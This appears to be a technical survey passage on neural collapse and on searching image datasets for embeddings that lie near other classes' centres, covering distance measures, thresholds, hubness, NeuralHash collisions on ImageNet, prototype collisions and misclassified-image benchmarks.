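Under complete neural collapse, all training images of a class have the same embedding, so the choice between the mean, the medoid and the image nearest the mean would not matter for them. *MahaVar* (2026) lists two further properties of a collapsed network besides the shrinking spread and the nearest-mean rule. Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and evenly spaced, and the weight vectors of the final linear step line up with them. Complete collapse takes prolonged training, but the trend towards it is visible earlier.

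Hui and colleagues tested whether the collapse extends to new images. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image sets, continuing after the networks stopped making training errors until the training loss was close to zero. The spread of the training images usually became very small, except for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and STL-10. The spread of the test images did not become negligible in any setting.

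Hui and colleagues distinguished two forms of collapse on new images. In the strong form, every new image lands on the point for its class. They argued that this is unrealistic because it would have to hold for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would be the best possible classifier. In the weak form, every new image lands on the point for some class, possibly the wrong one. They looked for the weak form by clustering the test embeddings of a ResNet-18 with k-means, and did not find it either.

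Under weak collapse, every misclassified image would have an embedding exactly at another class's centre. Weak collapse does not occur in these experiments, so a wrong prediction alone is not evidence that an image shares its embedding with another class's centre.

A 2021 paper by Galanti, György and Hutter reported that collapse carries over to new images. Hui and colleagues reply that its results do not meet their own definition, which requires the spread to vanish as training continues on a fixed number of images. But when they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread of the test images fell, while that of the training images rose.

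When a network has fully collapsed, a search for images that match another class's centre needs held-out images. The network has fitted its training labels, so it places every training image at the centre of its labelled class, even a picture of a cat labelled "dog", and none can match a different class's centre. Held-out images are spread out enough for the choice of centre to matter again.

Collapse is also weaker before the last layer. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer least. They call this result preliminary. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) found that the patterns of units active together within each class become more variable late in training, as the last-layer embeddings draw together. A class centre that works well at the last layer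 may therefore not work as well at earlier ones.

### When one centre is not enough

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) showed that a class can look collapsed and still have structure inside it. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 using only the five merged labels. The embeddings gathered into five groups, as neural collapse predicts, but each group contained two smaller ones, matching the original classes. The smaller groups remained after 1,000 passes through the training images.

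To measure how well the embeddings still distinguished the original classes, they divided each merged class into two clusters without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to recognise the resulting ten clusters. With clusters matched to classes in the way that gave the best score, the classifier reached about 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, close to that of a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels. If the test images had collapsed to five points, no classifier could have exceeded 50%, because each point would have represented two equally common classes.

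The mean of the merged class "airplane or dog" lies between the airplane group and the dog group. It is good enough for telling the five merged classes apart, because the gap between groups within a merged class is small compared with the distance between merged classes. But if a search for near collisions uses a threshold smaller than that gap, it needs separate centres for airplanes and dogs.

Yang and colleagues found this structure in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, and its strength depended on the training settings. It was also weaker when the classes merged into a broad category were alike. In a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, for example, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains.

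Ordinary classes may also form several clusters. In *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, Jamroż and Kurdziel (2023) modelled the training embeddings of each class in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, without fixing the number of clusters in advance. In the last two of the networks' four stages, the classes fell into two distinct groups. One group had a much higher average density, although its images were no closer together overall. Jamroż and Kurdziel inferred that each class in this group probably consists of several compact clusters with gaps between them, but their estimates of the number of clusters were too fragile to report. They did not find the two groups in a plain convolutional network.

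If they are right, a single mean is adequate for some classes but not for others in the same network. Each class has to be checked separately, since an average over all classes could hide the ones where the mean fails.

How well a class mean works as a centre also depends on how the network was trained. Ben-Shaul and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 without labels, by teaching them to give altered copies of the same image similar embeddings. Each copy's embedding was almost always closest to the mean for its own image, but an image's embedding was closest to its own class mean only about 41% of the time, even for training images. That is far better than the 1% expected by chance, but it means that the class mean is a weak summary of where the images in a class are.

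In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) analysed training that mixes two goals. The first is to draw images of the same class together. The second is to draw copies of the same image together while pushing different images apart. They proved that, with enough dimensions, the first goal alone reduces each class to a point. The second alone places all images equally far apart, so the choice of medoid is arbitrary. Mixing the goals can keep some spread within a class, which Lee and colleagues recommend because it helps when the embeddings are reused for other tasks.

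The direction in which a class's embeddings spread around their mean can matter more than how far they spread. In the DINOv3 model that Avidan and colleagues studied, 89 classes had a radius between 1.2 and 1.3, but their accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. Avidan and colleagues then randomly rotated each class's embeddings around the class mean, which left the radius and the means unchanged, and average accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. The errors had occurred because images deviate from their own class mean toward particular other classes.

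For 90% of a class's images, the strongest competitor was one of only about 14 of the 999 other classes, on average. The main rivals of "leopard" included the snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah, while those of "flute" included "stage". A stage looks nothing like a flute, but the two tend to appear in the same photographs, so an image labelled "stage" near the flute centre may contain a flute.

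## How a labelled image set is searched for matches

The search measures the distance from each labelled image's embedding to the centre of every class the image does not belong to. The arithmetic is simple, but it is difficult to choose a distance measure and a threshold, and to rule out matches that have nothing to do with invariance.

### The procedure

1. Choose a trained network and a layer, and settle on a distance measure and a threshold before looking at any results.
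2. Run every labelled image through the network and compute its embedding at that layer.
3. Take a valid centre for each class, based on images that are not part of the search.
4. Measure the distance from each image to the centre of every class except its own.
5. Keep every image that lies within the threshold of such a centre.
6. Look at the original pictures that remain and check their labels.

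The usual ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Comparing each image with the centres of the 999 other classes requires computing about 50 million distances. Comparing every image with every other image would require 50,000 × 49,999 / 2, or about 1.25 billion, 25 times as many.

With embeddings of 2,048 numbers, a graphics processor can search all pairs of images or compare each image with the class centres, but memory becomes a problem at earlier layers. The first layer of ResNet-50 produces 802,816 numbers per image, so the embeddings of 50,000 images take up about 160 gigabytes. A search of all pairs uses each embedding repeatedly, while a search against centres only has to keep the 1,000 centres, which take up about 3 gigabytes, and can discard each embedding after comparing it with them.

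Comparing all pairs of images can find matches that comparing images only with class centres would miss, such as two images that have matching embeddings far from either class centre. Vecchiato and Bruch (2026), in *Neighborhood Stability as a Measure of Nearest Neighbor Searchability*, note that finding the nearest neighbour of each of n points takes work proportional to n², while approximate methods reduce this to n^1.5 or n log n. Approximate methods can miss neighbours, which matters most when a search finds nothing, because matches may still exist.

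### Euclidean and cosine distance

Euclidean distance depends on both the lengths and the directions of two embeddings. Cosine distance depends only on their directions:

1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine distance is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for embeddings at right angles. Suppose a class centre is at (10, 0). An image at (5, 0) has a cosine distance of 0 from it and a Euclidean distance of 5. An image at (9, 3) has a cosine distance of 0.05 and a Euclidean distance of 3.2. The first image is the better match by cosine distance, but the second is better by Euclidean distance.

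This disagreement disappears if all embeddings, including the centres, are first scaled to length 1. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) shows that the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 − 2(x · y), which is twice the cosine distance. Both measures therefore rank images in the same order, and a Euclidean threshold of 0.2 is the same as a cosine threshold of 0.02.

Multiplying all embeddings by 10 multiplies every Euclidean distance by 10 and leaves every cosine distance unchanged, so neither ranking changes. Scaling only one entry can change the ranking. If one entry of a layer's output is multiplied by 10 and the next layer's weights for that entry are divided by 10, the network still gives the same answers, but the distances at that layer are different. For example, if the centre is at (1, 1), an image at (1, 2) is 1 unit away and an image at (3, 1) is 2 units away. Multiplying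 the second entry by 10 puts the first image 10 units away and leaves the second 2 units away.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied this kind of change to a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, altering the coordinates of the last hidden layer and adjusting the final weights to compensate. All predictions stayed the same, but the ten nearest neighbours of an image by cosine distance changed. The average overlap between the old and new lists was 0.72 (the number of shared images divided by the number that appear in either list), or roughly 8.4 shared neighbours out of 10.

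Which images count as closest to a centre therefore depends partly on arbitrary features of the network's coordinates. Exact collisions are unaffected, since equal vectors remain equal after any rescaling. For near collisions, Cain discusses whitening as one option, which transforms the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. Bouhsine advises using the distance that suits the network's training. CLIP, for example, learned by comparing image and text embeddings of length 1, so cosine distance suits it. An ordinary classifier's scores also depend on the embedding's length, which favours Euclidean distance. Bouhsine also warns that scaling embeddings to length 1 after training does not remove distortions that arose during training. A match that appears under both distances, with and without whitening, is less likely to be an artefact of the coordinates.

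### Why exact equality is rarely the right test

A search with a threshold of zero would keep only images whose embeddings exactly match the class centre. An embedding may consist of 2,048 numbers with many digits each, so two separate photographs will hardly ever match on all of them. If the centre is a medoid, the image most likely to match it exactly is another copy of the photograph it came from, and if the centre is a mean, probably no image will match.

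Rounding can also hide an exact collision or create one. Two images that collide in theory may get embeddings that differ in the last digits, because small rounding errors build up as a computer adds thousands of numbers. Coarse rounding can make different embeddings identical. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, looked for identical embeddings among prompts drawn from 100,000 texts in several language models and found none at normal precision or after rounding each number to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

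The exact test is still worth running first because it takes little computation and quickly finds duplicate files. A program can give each embedding a short code, called a hash, that is always the same for identical embeddings, and then look for repeated codes without calculating any distances.

### Three kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold above zero is a fixed number, but the same number can be strict at one layer and lenient at another. Nikolaou and colleagues used 0.000001 in their search for collisions in language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two of their 100,000 prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. With a threshold of 0.01, the loosest von Strauss tried, the closest pair would have been a near collision at the first layer but not at the last.

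Von Strauss adjusts distances by dividing them by the average length of the embeddings at the layer. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, divide by the square root of the number of entries, so that embeddings with more entries do not automatically produce larger distances.

Another approach sets the threshold at a fraction of the class's spread, such as half the average distance from its images to its centre. This adapts to the layer and the class, but varied images or a few outliers can raise the threshold and so produce more matches.

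A rank rule counts an image as a match if it is closer to the class centre than the median distance for the class's held-out images. Outliers have little influence on this threshold, and it is easy to interpret because a match is more central than a typical new member of the class.

Suppose five held-out images of a class lie 4, 5, 6, 7 and 28 units from the class centre, and an image from another class lies 5.8 units from that centre. The table shows whether the image from the other class matches, before and after halving all embeddings.

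| Rule | Original threshold | Match at 5.8? | Threshold after halving | Match at 2.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 3 | No | 3 | Yes |
| Half the average distance | 5 | No | 2.5 | No |
| Nearer than half of the held-out images | 6 | Yes | 3 | Yes |

Only the fixed threshold gives a different result after the scale changes. Removing the outlier at 28 would lower the average distance from 10 to 5.5, but the median only from 6 to 5.5.

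But the rank rule is lenient in high dimensions. In the earlier example of a class that varies independently in 100 directions, almost every image lies about 10 units from the mean, so the threshold is about 10. Two images at that distance in unrelated directions are about 14 units apart. An image can therefore pass the rule even if its embedding is not close to that of any image in the class. Researchers should also report the distance to the nearest real image of the class.

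All three rules draw a sphere around the centre, although a class rarely spreads equally in all directions. Avidan and colleagues found that, for 930 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, DINOv3 embeddings varied more along the direction of the class's own mean than along the direction of any rival class's mean. These classes had an average accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 60.1% for the other 70. A sphere wide enough to include the variation along a class's own mean may extend too far towards its rivals. One could fit an ellipsoid to each class instead, but 1,300 images are too few to estimate the spread in all directions of a 2,048-dimensional space.

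### What a match at the last hidden layer implies

If an image of class B is close enough to the centre of class A at the last hidden layer, the network is certain to misclassify it. The safe distance derived earlier for two images also applies to an image and a class centre. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by a margin m at the centre of A, and let w = w_A − w_B be the difference between their output weight vectors. The margin can fall by at most ‖w‖ times the distance from the centre, so A still scores higher than B for every image closer than m/‖w‖.

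With m = 6 and ‖w‖ = 2, the radius is 3. An image 2.5 units from the centre scores at least 6 − 2 × 2.5 = 1 point higher for A than for B.

If an image inside this radius is correctly labelled B, the network has misclassified it. The network may have predicted A, or a third class that scored higher, but not B. So if the network correctly classifies 45 of 50 held-out images of class B, at most five of them can lie inside the radius. An accurate network therefore has few such matches, and a network that classifies all its training images correctly has none among them.

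When the threshold is no larger than m/‖w‖ for the relevant pair of classes, a search at the last hidden layer therefore only has to check misclassified images. Measuring the distance is still useful because it distinguishes images that barely crossed the boundary between the classes from those deep inside the wrong one.

Most errors probably lie outside the radius. The nearest point at which A and B tie is 3 units from the centre, but an embedding can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the margin. The sphere may also be too small to contain anything. In the 100-direction example, a radius of 3 would include hardly any images of class A, so finding no B images there would be little evidence about the network. But with the rank rule's threshold of about 10, a matching B image could be classified correctly.

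### Why the bound does not carry over to earlier layers

The bound holds only where the scores are a linear function of the embedding, which they are not at earlier layers. If the later layers never stretch a distance by more than a factor of L, the safe radius becomes m/(L‖w‖). The three tenfold stretches in the earlier example would give L = 1,000 and shrink the radius from 3 to 0.003.

If we don't know the true stretch, we can't conclude from a near match at an early layer that the network makes a mistake. A photograph of a dog can lie near the cat centre at that layer and still be classified correctly, so a network with high accuracy can still have matches at early layers.

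### Duplicates, labels and ambiguous pictures

Some matches arise because the same photograph appears twice under different labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes a search for duplicates that takes each image's five nearest neighbours in DINOv2's embedding space and keeps those within a cosine-distance threshold. A search for collisions works in nearly the same way, so if both use the same network, neither can distinguish a duplicate from two different pictures with similar embeddings. Comparing the pixels, or embeddings from a different network, helps to tell them apart.

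Wrong labels are harder to deal with. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023) looks for them by comparing an image's distances to the nearest image with the same label and the nearest image with a different label. An image that lies much closer to another class may be mislabelled. But a correctly labelled off-class match gives the same result, so automatically removing the suspected images could remove the ones the search is meant to find.

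The search needs people to look at the images. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), which covers a collection of skin photographs, medical crowd workers judged duplicates and wrong labels as two separate tasks, and three board-certified dermatologists provided reference answers for the labels. Judging every pair would have been far too much work, but a search for off-class matches only needs people to check the images it keeps. It would be sensible not to tell them which class the network matched, so that this doesn't influence their answers.

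A label can also be correct but incomplete, as when a photograph labelled "dog" also shows a cat. Other pictures are ambiguous. Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification via Collisions*, use the term "class collision" for the same input occurring in two different classes, such as two patients with identical symptoms but different diseases. No classifier can separate such cases from the input alone. Likewise, if a blurred photograph could equally well show a wolf or a husky, a match between the two classes is not evidence that the network discarded useful information.

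### Points that lie near everything

In high-dimensional spaces, some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a surprisingly large number of others. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains them with 10,000 distances between points drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. In 300 dimensions, most distances were around 25 and none was below 20. When distances are so similar, a point slightly closer than the rest to the middle of the data becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, even though it is still far from all of them.

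Real image embeddings have hubs too. *GICDM* (2026) examined several image sets and networks, and ImageNet with DINOv2 was the least affected combination. Even there, the top 1% of images appeared in other images' lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images appeared in no list. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of images would appear in no list.

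A search that takes the images nearest to each centre always returns something, and hubs are likely to be over-represented in the results. A strict distance threshold gives some protection because hubs are not close to most points, but the rank rule gives less. In DINOv3, an embedding of almost zero length would be closer to the mean of an average class than a typical image of that class is, so it could match hundreds of classes at once. Counting how many centres each image matches, and how many classes each centre's matches come from, would reveal such cases.

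*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) points out that hubs also occur with cosine distance, so switching to it does not solve the problem. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) discusses centring, a family of methods meant to spread the data more evenly around the middle of the space. The simplest version subtracts the overall mean from every embedding, which can change cosine distances but not Euclidean distances.

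### The number of comparisons

If one in a million of the 50 million comparisons passed the threshold by chance, the search would return about 50 chance matches. Trying every combination of ten layers, two distance measures and three kinds of centre would raise the number of comparisons to 3 billion and the expected number of chance matches to about 3,000. The procedure therefore fixes the layer, distance measure and kind of centre in advance. A researcher who tries many settings should report all of them.

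A single match is enough to show that an image of one class lies within a given distance of another class's centre, however many comparisons it took to find it. But a claim that the network has a particular tendency to confuse flutes with stages requires evidence that this pair of classes has more matches than chance would produce. A fair test would be to pick the pair using one half of the images and count its matches in the other half.

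### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a search of 50,000 images finds no matches. If a fraction p of all similar images would match, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 6 in 100,000 such images would match. Here n is the number of images rather than the 50 million distances, because each image contributes 999 distances, which are not independent trials.

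The limit is much weaker for a single pair of classes. If none of 50 class B images lies near the centre of class A, that result is still compatible with almost 6% of B images lying there. Both limits apply only to photographs from the same source as the sample, and to the chosen network, layer, centre and threshold. They do not cover unusual photographs that the sample under-represents, or deliberately constructed images.

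Kreuer and colleagues compared all pairs among 2,000 DNA sequences and found no identical embeddings, but they state that this does not establish that every sequence has its own embedding. Von Strauss says the same about the 100,000 texts. Nikolaou and colleagues had a proof to support their 5 billion comparisons of prompts, but they describe extending it to vision transformers as an open problem, so it cannot support a search of images.

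In addition to random sampling, they took the ten prompts with the closest embeddings, extended each with every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. The equivalent for images would be to take the photographs closest to another class's centre and collect more like them. A search that finds no match should therefore still report its smallest distances. If the nearest off-class image lies just outside the threshold, a slightly larger image set might well contain a match, but this is much less likely if the nearest one is ten times the threshold distance away.

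## What searches of real images have found

No published study appears to have compared labelled photographs with the centres of other classes at a hidden layer, applied a distance threshold, and reported how many photographs fell within it and which ones. Some studies measured distances to class centres but didn't list the closest images. Others compared images with images or centres with centres, or looked only at predictions.

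### Distances to the centres of other classes

*Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2023) comes closest to the full search. It studies classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and defines a class separation ratio for each image at the last hidden layer:

R = (distance to the nearest mean of another class) / (distance to the mean of its own class)

An image with a ratio below 1 is closer to another class's mean than to its own. Computing the ratio gives the distance that matters most for a search, but the published figures are averages, which do not show how many images had a ratio below 1. For example, nine images with a ratio of 4 and one with a ratio of 0.1 average 3.61.

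Training with an extra penalty on the last-layer embeddings drew those of each class towards a single point and made the ratio more than 100 times as large as ordinary training did. Three other training methods raised it less than tenfold. Even when the average ratio is high, a misclassified image may still lie very close to the centre of the wrong class.

Other studies count the images that are closer to another class's centre than to their own. In the DINOv3 model that Avidan and colleagues studied, this was true of 14.5% of ImageNet images. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) uses the same comparison to measure neural collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) uses it on satellite data, assigning each pixel's embedding to the nearer of two class centres. This classified 90.2% of the pixels correctly,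 so the other 9.8% were closer to the wrong centre.

These counts use no threshold, so they include embeddings that are not close to any centre. In the satellite data, the average cosine similarity between a pixel and its own class's centre was 0.808, or an angle of about 36 degrees. The two centres were only 42 degrees apart. A pixel 40 degrees from the wrong centre and 45 degrees from the right one would count as an error under the nearest-centre rule, even though it would be too far from the wrong centre to be a near collision.

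### ImageNet photographs with the same NeuralHash

A 2021 search of ImageNet covered about a trillion pairs of images, although it did not use class centres. It used NeuralHash, a system Apple announced that year for detecting known images of child sexual abuse among photographs uploaded to iCloud. Bhatia and Meng (2022) describe how it works in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*. A convolutional network turns an image into an embedding of 128 numbers. The system then multiplies the embedding by a matrix of random numbers to get 96 weighted sums, and records each sum as 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These 96 bits are the image's hash. Each bit shows which side of a flat boundary, or hyperplane, the embedding lies on.

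Brad Dwyer (2021), of the computer-vision company Roboflow, computed the hashes of 1,431,168 ImageNet images and looked for matches. He found 8,272 bit-for-bit duplicate images and 595 other collisions. Most of the 595 were between altered copies of the same photograph, such as resized, cropped or watermarked ones. Two were between images of different objects, a nail and a snow ski in one case and a hatchet and a nematode (a kind of worm) in the other. Dwyer noted that these images had solid-colour backgrounds.

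Dwyer gave the rate as 2 in 2 trillion pairs, which he calculated by squaring the number of images. Squaring counts every pair twice and also pairs each image with itself. The correct number of pairs is

1,431,168 × 1,431,167 / 2 ≈ 1.02 trillion

so there was one collision between unlike objects for every 512 billion pairs, twice the rate he reported. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, also divide by two when they count the possible pairs among a million images.

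Dwyer thought his ImageNet rate was plausibly similar to Apple's. Apple had reported three false matches between 100 million images and its database of known illegal images, but Dwyer could not find out the database's size. With the corrected count, the two rates would be equal if the database held about 15,000 images. If it held a million, the ImageNet rate would be about 65 times Apple's.

The two collisions are very unlikely to be accidents of the hashing step. Bhatia and Meng describe an ideal system in which dissimilar images get hashes that look random and independent. With 2⁹⁶ possible hashes, such a system would produce an average of about 10⁻¹⁷ collisions among a trillion pairs. The embeddings of the nail and the ski must therefore have had something in common before hashing.

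They need not have been very close, though. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two embeddings with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. If the 96 hyperplanes are independent, the chance that two embeddings at an angle of θ degrees get the same hash is

(1 − θ/180)⁹⁶

The chance that two embeddings share a hash is 59% when they are 1 degree apart, 0.4% at 10 degrees and about 1 in 40 million at 30 degrees. In a search of a trillion pairs, even pairs 30 degrees apart could produce a match if there were enough of them. The hash also does not depend on an embedding's length, since doubling all 128 numbers does not change the sign of any sum. A shared hash is therefore weaker evidence than a small Euclidean distance between the embeddings.

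Dwyer reported his own search on his company's blog rather than in a peer-reviewed paper, but he put the colliding images in a public repository where others can check them. Bhatia and Meng cite his search as evidence that NeuralHash sometimes gives dissimilar images the same hash.

In a partial independent check, McKeown and Buchanan removed exact duplicates from a set of a million Flickr photographs, computed hashes with NeuralHash and five other systems, and grouped the photographs that had the same hash. The largest NeuralHash group had no more than five photographs, while a system based on colour put more than 20,000 into each of three groups. At Dwyer's corrected rate, a million photographs would contain about one collision between unlike objects. The Flickr result is compatible with that rate, but group sizes alone don't show whether the photographs in a group were altered copies or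 different objects.

Both searches required all 96 bits to agree, and a looser rule finds many more matches. Dwyer mentions that someone else found natural pairs whose hashes differed in only two or three bits. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) counted two hashes as a match if they differed in up to 10% of their bits, or nine of the 96. Under that rule, about 1% of harmless images matched something in the database. This rate is per image and Dwyer's is per pair, so the two are not directly comparable.

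The ImageNet search also differs from a search for off-class matches because it tested NeuralHash, which is meant to recognise copies of the same picture and so should give two different photographs of cats different hashes. An ordinary classifier is meant to treat all cats alike, so there is no reason to expect its collisions to be as rare. Dwyer also judged by eye whether two objects were alike, and did not report how many of the 595 collisions were between images with different ImageNet labels.

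### Class centres that nearly coincide

Two class centres can nearly coincide. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined this in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 with an existing method called PALM. PALM learns six prototypes for each of the 100 classes, or 600 in total. Each prototype is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in a 128-dimensional space and moves during training towards the images assigned to it.

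Peng and colleagues measured the cosine distance from each prototype to the nearest prototype of another class, and counted a distance below 0.01 (about 8 degrees) as a collision. They report that 55 pairs from different classes collided, and give the rate as 9.17%. Since 55 is 9.17% of 600, 55 is probably the number of prototypes involved rather than the number of pairs. The smallest distance was 0.000 to three decimal places. Most collisions were between classes that look alike, such as leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, and bus and train.

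To remove the collisions, Peng and colleagues set the number of prototypes separately for each class before training. They embedded the training images with DINOv2, modelled each class as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, and used a standard statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. Classes with more varied images could then have more prototypes. They compared this method with choosing the numbers at random and with giving the fitted numbers to the wrong classes.

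| Number of prototypes per class | Colliding prototypes | Smallest cosine distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Six for every class | 55 | 0.000 |
| Chosen at random | 25 | 0.005 |
| Fitted numbers, shuffled between classes | 18 | 0.008 |
| Fitted numbers, each for its own class | 0 | 0.013 |

Varying the number of prototypes per class removed more than half of the collisions even when the numbers did not suit the classes, and matching the numbers to the classes removed the rest. But the result of zero collisions depends on the threshold. The two closest prototypes were only 0.013 apart, or about 9 degrees, so at least one pair would have counted as a collision at a threshold of 0.02. Peng and colleagues also do not give the total number of prototypes for the alternatives. If some used fewer than 600, they had fewer pairs that could collide.

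These results compare centres with centres, so they do not show that any photograph of a leopard has a tiger's embedding. They do show that a search could find off-class matches merely because of the centres chosen. If a leopard prototype and a tiger prototype nearly coincide, every leopard image close to its own prototype is also close to the tiger's and would count as a match. Measuring the distances between the centres first would reveal this problem.

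The count also applies only to the 128-dimensional space, because the prototypes exist only there. An extra part of the network produces this space from the ResNet's own embedding.

### Altered photographs that land near another class

Altering a photograph can move its embedding closer to another class. Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, measured how often this happens on STL10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph and found the unaltered photograph with the nearest embedding. The collision rate is the share of altered photographs whose nearest neighbour belongs to a different class. The original photograph is among the possible neighbours, so a collision means that a photograph from another class was closer than the original.

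The experiment's networks included DINO, a vision transformer, and SwAV, a ResNet-50, which both learned from images without labels. It also used a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way to classify ImageNet images. The alterations were rotation by any angle, affine changes (combinations of rotating, shifting, scaling and slanting), added noise, and cropping.

| Alteration | DINO | SwAV | ResNet-50 trained with labels |
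|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 9.2% | 47.0% | 46.4% |
| Affine change | 0.0% | 15.9% | 21.0% |
| Noise | 22.4% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Crop | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

STL10's ten classes are equally common, so a neighbour chosen at random would belong to another class 90% of the time. On noisy photographs, SwAV and the ordinary ResNet-50 did only slightly better than chance. Cropping caused hardly any collisions in any of the three networks.

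Eikenberry and colleagues then asked whether an alteration moves all embeddings in much the same way. They found the single combination of rotation, reflection and shift of the embedding space that best aligned the altered photographs with the originals, applied it, and measured the collision rate again. For noisy photographs, the rate fell to 0.6% in DINO and 4.8% in SwAV, but only to 41.8% in the ResNet-50 trained with labels. For rotated photographs, it fell to 0.0%, 0.1% and 13.1% in the same three models.

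They conclude that alterations shift the embeddings of networks trained without labels in a consistent way. Part of the drop may occur simply because a rotation in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million adjustable parameters, so it can fit a limited number of photographs well even if there is no consistent shift. This cannot explain the difference between SwAV and the ordinary ResNet-50, since both have embeddings of 2,048 numbers.

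A network can retain information about an image's class despite a collision of this kind. A small extra network, trained to map altered embeddings back to their originals, raised DINO's accuracy on rotated photographs from 71.2% to 94.7%. It could not have done so if the embeddings it received no longer distinguished the classes. The same method failed on the ResNet-50 trained with labels, whose accuracy fell to about 50% even on unaltered photographs. A different method raised that network's accuracy on rotated photographs from 48.6% to 70.1%.

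The collision rate also differs from the full search because it is based on individual neighbours rather than class centres and has no distance threshold. An altered photograph can be far from every original and still count as a collision if the nearest one belongs to another class. Because the test uses altered versions of real photographs, the rates do not measure how often unaltered photographs would collide.

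### Unaltered photographs that networks misclassify

One much larger collection of unaltered photographs that networks misclassify is ImageNet-A, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2019. It contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They gathered candidates from websites and removed the ones that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. That network's poor performance therefore results from the selection, but other networks of the time also did badly. DenseNet-121, for example, got only about 2% right.

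Larger models later trained on captioned pictures did much better. CLIP classified about 77% of ImageNet-A correctly in 2021, and Google's CoCa about 90% in 2022. Most of the original mistakes were therefore avoidable, and researchers would have to check each network separately for any embedding matches behind them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also assembled ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images of things outside the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. The set tests whether a model is less confident about such images than about images of familiar classes.

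Spurious ImageNet, which Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues introduced in 2022, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Each photograph shows something that often accompanies the class, but not the class itself. For example, a network can give a high "hummingbird" score to a bird feeder without a bird, or a high "freight car" score to graffiti. The test is whether a network scores real images of the class higher than these photographs.

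Neuhaus and colleagues examined embeddings as well as predictions. To find the misleading features, they multiplied each entry of the last hidden layer by its weight for a class, then looked for the main directions in which the results varied across the class's training images. Some directions responded mostly to the background. A bird feeder and a hummingbird photographed at a feeder can therefore be alike along one such direction, which is enough to produce the same prediction, but their embeddings do not collide because they differ along many other directions.

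### Why a shared prediction is weaker evidence

Images with the same prediction can have embeddings that are far apart, even when the model's confidence is high. Confidence depends on the differences between the class scores, not on the distance to the class centre.

Suppose the last hidden layer has two numbers. The score for class A is the first number, and the score for class B is always 0. If the centre of A is at (10, 0), an image there is assigned to A with 99.995% confidence. An image at (10, 50) gets the same scores, although it is 50 units from the centre. A third image at (3, 0) is only 7 units away, but its confidence is 95.3%. If neither of these last two images belongs to A, a search for the most confident mistakes would therefore find the one at (10, 50) first.

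Experiments by Eikenberry and colleagues show that a classifier can mislabel an image whose nearest neighbour is from the right class, and correctly label one whose nearest neighbour is from another class. A classifier trained on DINO's embeddings of unaltered photographs misclassified 28.8% of rotated photographs, but only 9.2% of the rotated photographs had a nearest neighbour from another class. If both figures refer to the same photographs, at least 19.6% were misclassified despite having a nearest neighbour from the right class. With SwAV and noisy photographs, the classifier was wrong 59.2% of the time, while 74.7% of the photographs had a nearest neighbour from another class. On the same assumption, at least 15.5% were classified correctly despite having a nearest neighbour from another class.

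Misclassified photographs are still a sensible place to look for off-class matches at the last hidden layer, because any image within the safe radius of another class's centre must be misclassified. Comparing every photograph in ImageNet-A with the centres of the 999 other classes, using the ResNet-50 with which the dataset was selected, would require only about 7.5 million distance calculations. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose these photographs because the network misclassified them, so the number of matches would not show how common such matches are among ordinary photographs.

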